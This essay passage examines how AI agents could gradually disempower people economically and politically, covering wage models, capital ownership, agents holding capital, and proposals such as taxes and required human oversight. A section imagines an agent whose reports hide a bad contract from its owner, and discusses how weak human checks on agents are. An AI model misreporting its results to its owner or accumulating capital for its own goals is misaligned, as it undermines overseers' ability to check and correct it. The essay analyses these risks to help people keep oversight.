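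As AI takes over the work, people lose influence over firms both as workers and as consumers. Strikers lose their leverage once a firm can replace them with AI agents, and people without wages have little spending to withhold. Where a market already rewards something harmful, AI may supply it more effectively. The damage also spreads to politics, because a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money lobbying against limits on replacing them. Few firms could refuse to delegate to AI on their own, since they would lose business to competitors that delegated more.

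People could get richer even as they make a smaller share of economic decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The closest existing case is a rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from oil or another resource. Such a government can ignore most of its citizens if it keeps the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, overstates this when it counts Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty. Norway also found oil, but it was already a democracy and remained one. Oil income seems to make a government need its citizens less without determining how it will treat them.

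Founders are a small part of the workforce, so if agents replaced only founders, firms would still need staff and governments would still need taxpayers. But entrepreneurs decide what resources are used for. When the pharmacist orders her 500 machines, $400,000 goes towards a problem that a person noticed and cared about. Kulveit and colleagues list investment and the choice of suppliers among the decisions that AI may take over.

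Founding a firm is also one of the few ways that someone without much money or power can gain a lot of both. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that it has been surprisingly hard to buy talent with money. The rocket company Blue Origin began two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has beaten it decisively. SpaceX's founder was already rich, so he is an imperfect example of an outsider. If a fund could instead run a thousand AI copies of an excellent founder, it would not have to share the profits with a human founder.

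### Wages when computers can do the work

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to pay. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth, so its price rises without limit if the economy grows and the amount of it doesn't. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include energy, science and "decision making" as possible bottlenecks, and literature, hospitality and design as supplementary work. He assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The economy then automates every bottleneck, because leaving one to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy.

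Wages stay above zero in this model because computing power has other uses. An employer will pay a worker up to what it would cost to have computers do the same job. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing power to replace all of a country's workers, and each unit produces $1 billion of goods a year. Once computers can do everything, the workers together earn $100 billion a year, however much computing power the country adds.

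| Computing power in use | Total output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $200 billion | $100 billion | 50% |
| 900 units | $1,000 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
| 9,900 units | $10,000 billion | $100 billion | 1% |

Labour's share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*), where *H* is the computing power needed to replace all the workers and *Q* is the computing power in use. If some supplementary work is done only by people, the share is even lower, because employers leave that work to people only when people cost less than computers.

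Restrepo proves that, in a competitive economy, AI does not leave workers as a group worse off. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy already employs everyone where they add most, so they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would produce inside it. The proof fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for something scarce, such as land. It covers only total wages, so particular workers can still lose badly. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also finds that pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. It estimates that labour's share in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, although it too assumes competitive markets.

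So a falling share is weak evidence that workers are getting poorer, but stronger evidence that they are losing leverage. If every worker in the example went on strike, output would fall by half in the first row and by 1 per cent in the last, which is why Restrepo concludes that people would not be missed.

His assumption that AI can do every job leaves out the main dispute about entrepreneurs. If Klein is right that only people can supply original judgment, and growth depends on it, more computing power would make judgment more valuable. In a standard textbook case, where output is the square root of computing power times judgment, the people who supply the judgment receive half of all income however much computing power grows. A labour share of 50 per cent would look healthy even if one person in a thousand supplied all the judgment and the other 999 received none of that half.

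The high pay might also be temporary. Restrepo shows that people can earn a large premium while only they can do some bottleneck work, and lose it once computers can do that work too. Founders' pay could therefore peak just before machines can match them.

### Three outcomes

In the last row of the example, 99 per cent of income goes to whoever owns the computers. If ownership of computers resembled ownership of companies today, the owners would be a small group. In early 2026, the richest tenth of American households held about 87 per cent of company shares and mutual funds, the next 40 per cent of households held 11.6 per cent, and the bottom half held 1.1 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The top 1 per cent alone held about half of the total in late 2025, by the Federal Reserve's dollar figures.

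| | People keep original judgment | People keep only ownership | Agents hold and reinvest capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the income | Owners, and anyone paid for judgment | Owners | Agents, to a growing extent, and the remaining human owners |
| Who can change direction | The people who choose goals and businesses | Owners on paper, mostly agents in practice | Agents, unless governments intervene |
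| How many people take part | Anywhere from a few executives to millions of founders | Many receive something, but hardly anyone decides | Possibly none |

People would have the most influence in the first outcome. The pharmacist would still decide to do something about wasted medicine, even if agents did the forecasting and the selling. But people would also keep original judgment if a few hundred executives directed everyone else's capital, so the number of people involved matters as much as the role.

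In the second outcome, the pharmacist's grandchildren might own shares in a fund whose agents choose every business. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect this to end what they call "wealth churn". Today, new founders take business from established firms and some of them become rich, which limits the share of the economy that old fortunes can take over. When AI systems are the entrepreneurs, the new fortunes go to their owners, who are already rich. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a version where everyone gets equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stops changing. Trammell and Patel expect it to become more unequal, because the rich save more and can invest in private firms that small investors can't. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19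 per cent, and 42 per cent of Americans held no shares at all in 2022.

The third outcome would require agents to acquire capital, which the law doesn't currently let them own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes human-owned companies run by AI, describes one way this could begin. If such a company did well, its owner might rationally let the AI use some of the company's assets for its own goals, as a salary.

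*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that some capital will pass to independent agents because owners can't tell exactly how much each new venture is worth, and so can't capture all of its value. Even small losses add up if the agents reinvest. If 1 per cent of people's share of capital passes to agents in each round of investment, people own less than half after 69 rounds. If total wealth also grows by 10 per cent a round, people would by then be disempowered relative to the agents but about 360 times as rich as when they started.

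Beren's historical parallel is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but still lost its dominance to people who built factories. A commenter replying to *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong objected that many aristocrats gained personally from industry and some became industrialists. This is compatible with Beren's point, since a class can lose power while its members get richer. The parallel is also imperfect because the industrialists could own their factories.

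That difference largely explains why the forecasts conflict. Trammell and Patel expect today's owners to keep nearly everything, while Beren expects their share to shrink towards nothing. Which forecast is right depends on whether the profits of an agent's new business belong to the agent or its owner, and on whether anyone can enforce that rule.

### Fewer places to learn judgment

In the Baylor University article, Klein describes a paradox in which automation makes human judgment more important but removes the work through which people acquire it. Suppose a rental firm has 40 branch managers, who each decide what to stock and what to charge. They make some expensive mistakes, but after ten years the firm can choose its next chief from perhaps a dozen people with good records. If AI agents take over the branches, three executives make all the important decisions. Each of their choices now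 affects 40 branches, so their judgment matters more, but when they retire nobody else has had any practice. Klein warns that such a firm would adapt badly to surprises, and that its people might trust the software's answers too readily.

The decline could begin before automation does. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who expect AI to do a job have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

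Klein's paradox is most serious for a firm if AI can't acquire judgment. If AI can, the firm may do fine after its executives retire, but people in general would still lose something, because fewer of them could tell whether the agents were running the firm well.

### Reasons to expect people to keep their influence

Cheap agents could also give more people practice. If a launch cost $20,000 instead of $400,000, the pharmacist could afford twenty attempts and learn from each. People who could never have raised $400,000 could try too. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* accepts that AI tools have made it easier to start a firm, but warns that an investment fund could later run hundreds of AI-led startups and would no longer need human founders. Easier entry also means more competitors, so more people might found firms without many of them earning much.

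Ownership has a further advantage over work because a share entitles its holder to dividends whether or not anyone needs her labor. Companies already pay dividends to pensioners who do no work for them. Large investors want courts to enforce property rights, which also protects small investors. Kulveit and colleagues reply that states have seized property before, and that a state with automated police would have less to fear from the owners. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics, arguing that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work and entrepreneurship.

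Institutions may also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Widespread fear of AI could therefore lead to new laws, boycotts or serious conflict long before people had lost their influence. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

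This is a good objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, but they mainly answer that economic pressure would also affect politics and culture, making resistance harder but not impossible. The objection is less reassuring if nobody resists until late, because strikes and boycotts work best while firms still need workers and customers.

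### Whether an owner controls what she can't evaluate

Suppose the pharmacist lets an agent run her rental firm and it reports a profit of $50,000. She can dismiss the agent, but she has little idea when she should, because she can't see that another plan would have earned $80,000, or that a contract the agent signed will cost her a lot of money in three years.

Beren thinks shareholders are already in roughly this position. Managers know a company from the inside, while investors spread their money and attention over many companies, so ownership mostly protects them against the worst abuses. He expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that work faster than people and understand more. But shareholders who know nothing about a company still receive dividends, because auditors, courts and rival bidders check the managers for them. The pharmacist could rely on similar checks.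 If ten comparable firms used different agents, she could at least see whether hers had done worst. A second agent could audit the first, though two agents built on the same model might miss the same problem. These checks would not help much with a business that had no close equivalent.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use LLMs, argues that deferring to an AI system doesn't in itself disempower people, but that it does when it leaves them with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really their own. By that standard, the pharmacist could leave every price and contract to the agent and still have some control if she could visit a few care homes and see whether they were throwing away less medicine. She would lose that control if everything she knew about the homes came from the agent's reports. Owners who care only about profit may be easier to mislead,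 because they have no reason to visit.

So an owner can control an agent without understanding its decisions, but only as far as she can recognise and check the results herself. Checking results involves much less than what Klein means by judgment, and it gets harder the longer the results take to appear.

### Proposals for keeping people's influence

Several proposals would spread the income from capital more widely. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. In the last row of his model's example, a 10 per cent tax on the income from computers would raise $990 billion, nearly ten times workers' combined earnings. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, heavier taxes on large inheritances with subsidies for small ones, and rules that help small investors pool their money to get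 the same returns as large investors.

Trammell and Patel also give the main objections to taxing capital. When growth comes from accumulating capital, a tax that discourages saving slows growth by more than it would today. Capital can also move abroad, and it moves faster when returns are high. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she then reinvests all her returns in the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the second country will have twice as much of her capital as the first after about eight years. If it earns 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would have to be global, which they admit would be hard to achieve. Taxing land and other natural resources avoids both problems, but these produce only about 5 per cent of the world's income. And if human founders still matter, as in the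 first outcome, a heavy tax on capital might discourage the pharmacist from launching.

*Position* proposes taxing each token of text that AI models process, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax could cause part of the problem it is meant to prevent. If a government was funded by token taxes and paid everyone an income, it would depend on AI companies, and its citizens would depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who have lost their influence over the economy must then rely entirely on their influence over the state.

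Giving people shares instead of payments would reduce that dependence, and Trammell and Patel think that only redistributing capital itself would keep power widely spread. But people who were short of money might sell their shares and have no wages to buy them back. Trammell and Patel consider limiting how fast people may spend what they own, which would protect them by restricting how they use their own property. Wider ownership alone would also do little to move people from the second outcome to the first, since millions of shareholders can leave every decision to the same few agents.

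Other proposals reserve decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI systems from owning assets. Beren would prevent agents from gaining the ability to copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and thinks firms have little reason to build such agents anyway. Some owners might have a reason, though, given the salaries described in *How to Count AIs*. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that firms will try harder to evade a restriction the more profit it costs them, and that countries without the restriction may grow faster. They expect such laws to be mostly stopgaps.

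Required approval can also become a formality. A manager who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A law could instead reserve a few large decisions for people, such as whether to enter a new line of business, so that they would have time to think about each one. They would still need to have learned how to make such decisions.

To address that problem, Klein wants final decisions to stay with people who are accountable for the results, and wants firms to give employees at every level some discretion so that they develop judgment. But a firm that lets a trainee run a branch that an AI agent would run better pays for her mistakes and may then lose her to a competitor, so most firms would prefer that somebody else did the training. Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to tax AI revenue and subsidise human participation in key sectors could cover the cost. The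 trainees would then depend on the subsidy, and a government that no longer needed their work could end it.
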